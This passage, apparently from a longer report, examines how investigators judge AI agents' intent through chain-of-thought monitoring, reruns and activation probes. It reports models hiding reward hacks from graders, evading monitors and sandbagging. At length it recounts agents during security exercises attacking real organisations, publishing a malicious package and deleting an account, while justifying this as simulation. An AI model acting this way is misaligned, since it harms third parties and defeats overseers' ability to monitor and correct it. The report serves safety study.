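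Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. With the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% and 19%. When either model used information that it had apparently obtained improperly, it usually did not mention where the information came from.

*CRoS* (2026), a later paper on training models to reason more faithfully, tightens the design by using only hints that suggest wrong answers and only questions that the model gets right without a hint. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions correctly, switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them, and acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40. Its score is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the model did not follow the hint.

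These experiments show that an investigator should not conclude that a model had no misaligned intent just because its written reasoning doesn't mention any. The experiments are a poor guide to how often agents conceal long plans, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. A model might also leave out a hint because it seems too trivial to mention.

More recent results are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three early reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, though the study used only hints that appealed to a user's opinion. The paper also cites evidence that a model can look faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits important factors.

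Most of the evidence about the newest models comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's internal tests still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in the company's more powerful models. OpenAI's tests suggest that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less faithful in some scenarios than that of a model from the previous generation. The companies use different tests, so these results can't show which company's models have more faithful reasoning.

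### Tasks too hard to do without writing

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. For a long calculation, it usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. If an agent has to write out a plan to carry it out, a monitor can read the plan. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies from 2025 that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

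The Hugging Face transcripts were informative partly because the agents had to keep track of a difficult, many-step attack and wrote about it at length. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

A model's written reasoning is better evidence of its plans than of its motives. A model may need pages of text to work out a ten-step plan, but its reason for the plan can be a single thought that it never has to write down. The billing agent, for example, can prefer the option that takes less effort without writing out any reasoning. An investigator may therefore have a faithful record of how an agent did something without knowing why it did it.

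The protection also weakens as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examined what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control its contents. Both are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can catch a model misbehaving, but the researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

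Better pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, is one reason models show less of their reasoning in writing. Researchers measure the success of pretraining by perplexity, which is how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. Developers try to lower perplexity because it makes models more capable, so even careful developers can lose visible reasoning.

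Changes to a model's design can have the same effect. Media reports describe Astra as a looped transformer, a model that passes its internal results through some of the same layers several times before it produces the next token. This design would let it do more thinking between words. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports, but its documentation states that the set of tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning "is greatly expanded".

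Government testers at AISI report a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026): several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Grading the reasoning during training

In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another AI model, scores a model's attempts at a task. If the grader can read the model's reasoning and deducts points for plans to cheat, the model can raise its score either by cheating less or by writing about it less.

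In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers deliberately based part of their agents' training reward on a monitor that read the agents' reasoning. Light training made the agents more capable and better aligned, but with heavier training they learned to hide their intent while continuing to cheat.

Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. The model did not mention 11.2% of its reward hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. A monitor that relied entirely on the model's words could therefore have caught at most 888 of every 1,000 hacks at the start and 636 at the end.

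Over one training run, features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. Someone who counted only those words would have thought the model was hacking less. In a comparable run where Google DeepMind hid the reasoning from the grader, the model mentioned its hacks at about the same rate throughout, so grading the reasoning is a likely cause of the decline.

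Developers have also graded reasoning by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that graders could read the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models. It found the error by running a newly built detection system on past training. The details here come from Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, whose author saw an early draft of OpenAI's account. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

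OpenAI concluded that the error probably did little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a general measure of how well monitors could use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also ran experiments in which similar grading did not change several properties of the reasoning. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to this pressure than any released model's training did.

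The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose the affected grader, which scores 1.5% of training attempts, marks down only the 0.1% of those in which the model mentions a wish for power. That is 15 in every million training attempts. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the general measure would stay the same.

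The reviewer tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed statements of this kind. The risk depends partly on how much training OpenAI did, which is commercially sensitive. The reviewer argued that even the tiny affected share of that training could exceed the amount used in almost any published experiment. Correcting the slip weakens that argument but doesn't refute it. The reviewer thought the published evidence would be "absolutely not convincing" to someone who suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively.

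A developer can also shape a model's reasoning without grading it. Training the model to write acceptable answers can change its reasoning, and training it on text from earlier models can pass on their habits. The reviewer thought both effects could plausibly matter more than the accident. This is a problem for investigators because a company can truthfully say it never graded a model's reasoning and still have taught the model to leave things out.

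Training can also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning contains information about its output. Their team tried it on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made harder to monitor, and the reasoning of all three became easier to monitor. Because the method doesn't use a monitor, it doesn't reward a model for fooling one. But reasoning can predict an action without explaining it. If the billing agent wrote "I will copy two hundred invoices", a reader would know what it was about to do but not why.

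### How much control current models have

A model that can't control its reasoning will struggle to hide anything in it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were bad at controlling their reasoning, even when researchers told them how to reason. The models also had less control after further training and when they reasoned for longer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence of steganography and suggested that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

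OpenAI's findings come largely from tests that told Astra to evade monitoring, so they mostly don't show whether it would choose to do so on its own. The company found Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, some of that difference could be due to what Astra left out of its reasoning.

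Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon has no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for length. This is not very reassuring because, as Cheng points out, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, since the test did not yet exist.

People also have to be able to understand the model's reasoning. Google DeepMind describes Argon's reasoning as legible, though harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In a recent report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside excerpts from the reasoning, presumably because the originals were hard to understand. Anyone who judges intent from these interpretations also relies on the judgment of whoever wrote them.

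### Admissions and excuses

A model's admission that an action is forbidden is usually stronger evidence than its assurance that the action is harmless. Courts similarly accept some second-hand statements because they damaged the speaker's interests, on the theory that people rarely incriminate themselves falsely. The comparison with AI is loose because it is unclear what a model would lose by admitting something, unless its training penalised admissions.

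There is a better argument for the asymmetry. An agent that has not noticed a rule will rarely write that it is breaking one. But an agent that sees nothing wrong and an agent looking for an excuse might both write that an action is harmless. Suppose investigators start by thinking it equally likely that an agent knew or did not know that its action was forbidden. The percentages in this example are invented:

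| Feature of the reasoning | How often, if the agent knew | How often, if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an admission | 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% |
| Contains no admission | 70% | 99% | 0.71 | 41% |
| Contains an assurance of harmlessness | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 44% |

If training makes both kinds of agent write admissions only a third as often, the likelihood ratio for an admission is still 30, so finding one is as informative as before. But investigators will find far fewer admissions, and the absence of one is almost no evidence of innocence, since it lowers the probability only to about 47%.

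Real transcripts often contain both statements that recognise a rule and statements that justify breaking it. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, the agent recognised that an unambiguous rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It then broke the rule, hid this from the user and produced plausible justifications. Its recognition of the rule is strong evidence that the agent knew it was breaking it. The justifications are weak evidence that it thought the action was acceptable, especially since it also reasoned about what evaluators could see.

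When an agent excuses an action in its written reasoning, the excuse can show that it saw a possible problem with the action. The billing agent had a reason to write "reading changes nothing" only because it had noticed a rule that might forbid reading. An agent that writes "this server is probably simulated" has considered that the server might be real. Neither statement proves a knowing violation, but both are evidence that the agent had thought about the problem.

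A stated belief that would excuse an agent's actions is more credible when the agent's behaviour fits it. For example, an agent might write early on that a server is a mock-up and later openly name the server in its report to the user. The belief is harder to credit if the agent writes it just before the attack and then tries to hide what it did. Companies can also misjudge such statements, and Anthropic later withdrew a claim about what Claude had believed during one of its incidents.

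### Role-play and suspected tests

A model's written admission is weaker evidence of intent when the model may be role-playing. If a prompt reads like a thriller, the model may write "I know this is forbidden" because the character would think it. If agents that don't believe they are breaking a real rule write such lines in 20% of runs instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio for an admission falls from 30 to 1.5, and the probability of a knowing violation falls from 97% to 60%.

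The tone and purpose of an admission can help show how much weight it deserves as evidence of intent. When the Hugging Face agent acknowledged that its user had authorised only the target server, it was making a matter-of-fact note about the limits of a technical task, and the setting did not invite it to play a villain. A theatrical confession in an invented story deserves less weight, though it may still show that the model had read and understood the rule.

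A model's suspicion that it is being tested mainly weakens excuses for its actions. A model that truly believes nothing is real and a model that wants a reason to continue can both write that they are in a simulation. The reruns of Mythos 5 showed that such a statement can't establish whether the model believed it.

A model that suspects a test may also write with a grader in mind. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task "metagaming" and warns that models may stop writing it down legibly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming from oversight gaming, in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. OpenAI measures only the metagaming that appears in written reasoning, so a lower rate could mean either that models think less about their graders or that they write less about them.

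Statements of good intent, like excuses, are weak evidence of what a model intends. In 2025, OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but OpenAI cautioned that the models might have become better at recognising tests, and that its results depended on being able to trust the models' reasoning. A model with this training is likely to write about the rules whether or not it means to follow them, so an investigator can learn little from a promise to obey. A statement that it is about to break a rule is much stronger evidence, because its training gave it little reason to write one.

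## How rerunning an incident tests a motive

Investigators can sometimes tell whether a model sincerely believed it was in a simulation or was making an excuse. They return to a point in the transcript, change what the model sees there, and let it continue. If the model acted only because it held the belief, good evidence against the belief should stop the action. Anthropic tried this on the intrusions it discovered in the summer of 2026. Its first explanation relied largely on what its models had written, and the reruns helped persuade the company to withdraw it.

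### Four intrusions during security exercises

All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside firm. In these exercises, a model has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, and none listed the systems it was allowed to attack. In seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, Claude entered the systems of real organisations. The internet connection was already open, so the models did not escape from anything, as a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* states.

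Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at its 30th action. By about the 70th, it had settled on a plan to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software, and wait for the fictional target to install it. Publishing the package took more than 1,300 further actions. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's live database.

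An unreleased research model lost its assigned target when the exercise automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, found the internet, and used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into one of them. Near the end, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

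Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its assigned target and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four separate runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command did not work, and it tried to give up seven more times. In the meantime, it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic has examined this case less closely than the others, so the reruns described below concern the first three.

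The incident at AISI in which Mythos 5 attacked real people is not one of the four. Anthropic noted in August that the testers in that incident had given the model internet access on purpose.

### The July account and the September account

On 30 July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had "believed" the systems it first encountered were part of the simulation, and that the prompt made this arguably reasonable. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also took some comfort that, after recognising a real system, the oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, had carried on, while the newest, the research model, had stopped. Anthropic cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

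The transcripts contained passages that fitted this account, although an excuse could have read the same way. Mythos 5 noted that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups looked like those of the real internet, and wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the certificates securing its connections and partly because the clock showed 2026.

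By 31 August, Anthropic was describing two alignment issues alongside the security failure, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The company fully reversed its position on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was what Claude said it believed. It blamed the error on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

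This retraction reopened the question of whether Claude knew its targets were real, but it did not show that Claude knew. Anthropic then tried to answer the question with methods that depend less on the model's own account.

### Questions in the middle of a run

One method is to cut a transcript off at some point, add a message in which a person asks what is going on, and record the model's answer. The original run is over, so the question goes to a fresh copy of the model, which is given the transcript as its own history. Investigators can ask the same question at many points in the transcript and see how the answers change.

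Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even though it saw far more of the real internet as it went on. Shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. The figure was around 15% by about the 250th action and near zero when the model published the package.

The answers also shifted sharply at points where nothing outside the transcript had changed. When a transcript grows too long for the model to read at once, the surrounding program compacts it by replacing older material with a shorter version. The rate of acknowledgements fell to almost zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second. The model's stated view of the world evidently depended a good deal on how the transcript presented earlier events.

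Anthropic then described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27%. The rise is consistent with a model that keeps its doubts from people, but also with one that takes an invitation to speak privately as a request for doubts.

Mythos 5 contradicted itself when questioned further. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. Across the cases where Mythos 5 had admitted some possibility of harm, it took the admission back 56% of the time when asked why it was continuing, and stopped or scaled down its plans 7% of the time. Anthropic argues that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. In the exchange above, the second question contained no new information about the target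 and the lower estimate removed the reason to stop, so an ordinary change of mind seems less likely.

By contrast, Opus 4.7 agreed in 89% of answers that the company was real, and claimed in 75% that it had permission to be in the company's systems. Many answers suggested that the organisers had arranged this with the company. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

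The second question nearly states the objection, so that unanimous concession is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic found that wording influenced the answers throughout, and that "What's going on?" often got a different answer than a direct question about the internet did. Such answers are better evidence of what a model can work out when prompted than of what it was considering during the run.

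### The same evidence out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 was unable to recognise a real system. It showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. It did the same with the evidence the research model had gathered while deciding whether the internet was real.

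| Judgement of the evidence | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Real, when shown alone | 79% | 66% |
| Real, during the run | 1% | 31% |
| Simulated, during the run | 72% | 38% |
| Ambiguous, during the run | – | 24% |
| No view, during the run | 27% | 7% |

Mythos 5 plainly had the ability. Silence doesn't explain the gap either, because Mythos 5 called fewer than 2% of the results real even among those on which it took a position during the run. The research model's figures cover only the period when it was debating the question, which Mythos 5 hardly debated, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

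Some of the gap may still be reasonable. The fresh copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. Someone who trusts that instruction should explain away a few realistic details, especially in an exercise that is meant to look realistic. But this can't go on indefinitely. Take a reader who starts with a 1% probability that the internet is real, and assume that each clue is independent and twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation (the numbers are invented):

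After 3 clues: odds of 8 to 99, or about 7%

After 7 clues: odds of 128 to 99, or about 56%

After 10 clues: odds of 1,024 to 99, or about 91%

Clues overlap in practice, so a fair reader's confidence that the situation was real would rise more slowly than this, but it would still rise. Mythos 5's confidence fell. It also never tested its surroundings systematically, whereas the research model at least did so before reaching the wrong conclusion.

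The 79% figure has a weakness. A direct question prompts the copies to look for signs that the results are real, and a copy that called everything real would score even higher. A natural control would be to show the same copies results from an actual simulation and count how many of those they also call real.

### Changing what the model sees

Resampling can measure what a model does, whereas the methods so far measure what it says. A model generates text partly at random, so a transcript is one of many that could have followed from the same beginning. *Thought Branches* argues that a single sample is therefore a poor basis for claims about causes. Investigators run the model many times on each version of the transcript and compare how often it takes the action.

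*If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a company can replay an incident only if it has stored the full transcript and copies of the files involved. Even then, it can't restore live outside services to their earlier state, and it wouldn't want to attack them again. The post suggests having a language model make up plausible tool results instead. Anthropic did this with Claude for reruns longer than one step.

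Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident from two points early in the run: action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, just before it committed to the PyPI plan. It edited the preceding tool results to make the surroundings look more real or more simulated, for example by changing the certificate details. In reruns from action 67, realism cues raised the share in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns whichever version it saw. From action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of reruns, and the edits again had no significant effect. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

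Anthropic then added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In reruns with this line, the model never tried to upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing.

This can be read in at least two ways. Mythos 5 may have taken the realism cues seriously and been willing to act anyway unless it was certain of doing harm, or the cues may have changed little besides what it wrote. Another result gives the second reading some support. At the end of the reruns, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems, and realism cues raised the rate at which it acknowledged this only from 10% to 17%, with wide margins of error. Under either reading, the model's belief that it was in a simulation was not an ordinary factual mistake that somewhat better evidence would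 have corrected.

The model seems to have kept going partly because it had already started. Anthropic reran it from points near its harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one step of its own activity followed it, and 40% when three steps did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

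**Opus 4.7.** This model had already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of that should not have mattered. If it was relying on an assumption that it had permission, evidence against permission should have mattered a great deal. The reruns bore out both predictions:

| Version of the transcript | Only viewed pages or data | Went further, for example by trying to change data | Total acting against the real target |
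|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system denying permission | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The exact percentages are consistent with 48 reruns of each version. If so, the first two rows differ by only one rerun, and the true rate in the last row, where the result was zero, could be as high as about 6%. The fall from 69% to 23% is much too large to be due to chance.

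For Opus 4.7, the reruns largely confirmed what the model had written. It thought a real company was part of the exercise, and it mostly stayed away when it learned otherwise. The reruns also showed that it had examined this assumption very little, since it raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns of the key moments.

The most encouraging finding in July was that the research model stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic reran the model from that point, for up to ten actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

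The 5.5% is more reassuring if successive decisions are independent. If the model had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and within 500 actions about 94% of the time. If instead only a few runs are likely to stop, most might never do so. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Evidence that the company was real affected whether this model stopped. The model no longer stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one. It stopped every time when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

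Another edit to the instructions allowed the model to end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In every rerun that started when the model discovered its target was gone, it took this option within four steps. In reruns that started later, when the model was debating whether the internet was real, it did so within ten steps 40% of the time.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

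Anthropic identified two tendencies from this. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve a task even when this could do harm.

Biased reasoning, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, differs from the unfaithful reasoning that the hint experiments look for. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) explains that a model's written reasoning could accurately record how it reached a conclusion and still mislead a reader, because the process was slanted towards an outcome. Mythos 5 may have written down exactly what it was thinking, but a reviewer who established this would still not know whether to trust the conclusion.

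The strongest evidence of bias comes from cases where the same model read the same material differently depending on what it had already done. The research model's behaviour under questioning is further evidence. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 replies. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with its task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. When Anthropic pointed out the slant in its earlier reasoning, it always conceded at least some bias, though the question was leading.

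If the evidence was misleading, other models should have made the same mistake. Anthropic gave several models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the moment of commitment and recorded their next step. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined to go ahead in every rerun, while Mythos 5 itself declined in about 23%. This counts against the July suggestion that the mistake was reasonable. The research model's mistake is easier to excuse, because Opus 5 almost always went ahead as well when Anthropic repeated the exercise with that model's transcript.

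The three cases described as reckless involve quite different states of mind. Mythos 5 comes close to recklessness in the Model Penal Code's stricter sense, because it had written that the upload would be an attack if the internet was real, and it went ahead in reruns where it said the internet might be real. Opus 4.7 hardly ever considered whether it had permission, which is nearer to what the Code calls negligence. The reruns do not establish that either model knew it was doing something its developer did not want. Anthropic calls both patterns misalignment, but neither has been shown to meet the narrower definition that requires such knowledge.

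The results don't support the idea of a hidden goal. The models worked on their assigned exercises throughout, and none tried to conceal what it had done. The early Opus 4.6 tried to stop eight times. The research model's readiness to leave is stronger evidence, because a model that wanted access to outside systems for its own purposes would have had little reason to leave. We learn less from that experiment about Mythos 5, whose behavior most needs explaining.

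The reruns also do not show deliberate deception. Anthropic found no evidence in Mythos 5's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. The private-note result and some tentative readings of the model's activations hint at doubts that it did not write down, but such doubts do not show that it decided to deceive anyone.

Anthropic also looked for a cause in training, as METR had wanted investigators of such incidents to do. It found no single root cause, but it did find that Mythos 5's training had left out some exercises meant to teach appropriate limits. Some of these exercises made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had worried that the exercises made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared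 with 4.1 for the released version. This suggests that the bias is at least partly a habit that training can weaken.

### How far the reruns can be trusted

A model may not respond to an edited transcript as it would to real events. *Thought Branches* compared sentences that researchers inserted into a model's reasoning with sentences the model itself produced at the same point. In a blackmail scenario, the researchers' sentences had no effect on the model's immediate plans about 25% of the time, compared with 11% for the model's own. When an edit changes nothing, the reason may therefore be that the edit was poor, not that the factor it tested is irrelevant. This is a serious objection to many null results, but it is weaker against the main one here because Mythos 5 wrote about the realism cues in most of the reruns, so it clearly noticed them.

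Neutral edits can also change an agent's behavior. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), inserting a neutral sentence that named no action changed an agent's preferred action in 9.6% of cases. Similarly, when Anthropic began the research model's reasoning with a neutral statement, the rate of stopping rose from 5.5% to 14%. The fairest baseline for the statement that the company was real is therefore 14%, and the effect is still very large against that baseline.

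*Why did my model do that* found careful edits to be by far the most effective check on an explanation, but an edit can still change more than intended. The line that stopped Mythos 5 stated that the host was real, but it may also have come across as a warning from whoever ran the system. If the warning stopped the model, the result doesn't show that its beliefs about the host controlled its behaviour.

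A rerun that starts in the middle also includes everything before that point, and models tend to continue as they began. In one case in *Why did my model do that*, DeepSeek R1 was deceptive in order to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had invented for it. The 5.5% figure comes from a model that had already spent many hours attacking other people's systems, so it is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave badly from a fresh start. It is more useful for explaining the incident, because the model in the original run had also spent those hours attacking systems.

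To see how models behave from the beginning, Anthropic built simulated exercises that models could solve only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These runs avoid the problem of inherited misconduct, but in every harmful run the model had concluded, this time correctly, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour.

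Absolute rates from any such setup deserve caution and are less dependable than comparisons between versions of the setup. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) found that, on the same set of conflicts, a model chose the harmful action 48% of the time when it described its next step in a sentence and 74% of the time when it had to make a tool call.

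The same applies to errors by the AI graders that sorted most of the answers and actions. Anthropic's staff could not check them all. Howe and Carroll had an AI grader and a human score 50 examples for motivated reasoning on a five-point scale. The two gave the same score on 27 examples and were within one point of each other on 46, which is close enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. If a grader missed a fifth of Opus 4.7's actions in every version, the measured rates of 69% and 23% would correspond to true rates of about 86% and 29%, and the notice would still have cut the rate by two-thirds.

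That defence fails if the edit, or the model's own reasoning, influences the grader. A monitor that Anthropic uses to review stored transcripts flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A grader that reads the same arguments could make the same mistake, so measures based on what the model did are safer than those that require judging why.

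Anthropic was investigating its own products. It chose the points to rerun, wrote the edits, designed the graders and decided what to publish. In a letter released by the office of US Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked the company to commit to publishing the results of its resampling and belief-testing experiments, along with METR's full findings. Anthropic's September conclusions are less flattering to the company than its July ones, which makes them more credible. But Anthropic also has a reason to prefer "biased reasoning" to deception as an explanation, because it believes its current training methods can probably correct biased reasoning. The distinction between the two depends on what it means for a model to believe something, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about that.

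Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of that run. Repeating the experiments also requires access to the models, and the research model is not public. METR, which is investigating all four incidents, is in a much better position than the public to repeat them.

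## What a model's internal activations add

Reruns show how a model's behaviour depends on what it reads, but they can't reveal a doubt or an aim that it never wrote down. Investigators therefore also examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In one training run, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True", without explaining why. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the activations, translated into words, suggested the model was thinking about a grader and meant the line to mislead it.

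Evidence from a model's internal activations becomes more important as models write down less of their thinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. It adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

### Recovering activations from a log

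A language model processes text in layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers that the next layer works from. Ordinary logs leave these out, partly because they would take up so much space. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, would produce 2 megabytes for every token. A transcript of three million tokens would need 6 terabytes. (These sizes are illustrative.)

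Developers can instead recompute the activations when they need them. The activations depend on the text and on the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so feeding the stored text through the same model should reproduce them almost exactly. Unlike a rerun, this generates no new output, because the model only processes the text it read and wrote before.

Computing activations from a log requires a working copy of the model and the exact text it had in front of it at each step. That text can be hard to recover because the program running the model compacts long transcripts along the way. An investigator with the full history but not the compacted versions would compute activations for text that the model never saw in that form.

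Examining a model's activations requires access to the model, which outsiders rarely have. METR therefore could not examine the activations of most agents in the Hugging Face attack. The Mythos 5 transcript is public, but only Anthropic and people it gives access to can examine the activations that produced it.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that tests for one concept in a model's activations. To build one for "this system is real", researchers would collect and label passages about real and simulated systems, then run them through the model. They would then find weights that give high scores to activations from the passages about real systems and low scores to the others. If each activation had only two numbers and the weights were 2 and −1, an activation of (3, 1) would score 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and an activation of (1, 2) would score 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so a cut-off of 3 would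 separate them.

Researchers usually test the probe on labelled passages that were not in its training data. A good result shows that the probe can tell the two groups apart, but it may be using some other difference between them. If the real systems in the examples all had longer web addresses, the probe might have learned to detect long addresses. Researchers can check for this by testing it on passages that break the pattern, such as ones in which a real system has a short address.

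The labels are a deeper problem for anyone investigating intent. Researchers know whether a system is real or simulated, so they can label it, but they can't label a doubt that the model didn't express. A probe trained on these labels might therefore detect realistic details in the text, whether or not the model drew any conclusion from them.

Labelling examples does seem to be worth the effort. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to detect harmful text by selecting individual neurons, which requires no labels. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Probes also take little compute to run, and because they only add up numbers, there is little room for fabrication in their output. But a probe detects only what someone thought to look for, and it may miss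 information that a model stores in a more complicated way.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, turns an activation into a written description without anyone choosing a concept in advance. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the method, which uses three copies of the same model:

1. Researchers pass text through the first copy, which they leave unchanged, and collect an activation.
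2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives the activation and writes a description of it.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training adjusts the second and third copies so that the reproduction comes closer to the original.

The idea is that a description must contain real information about an activation if another model can rebuild the activation from it. Researchers score the result by the share of variance explained:

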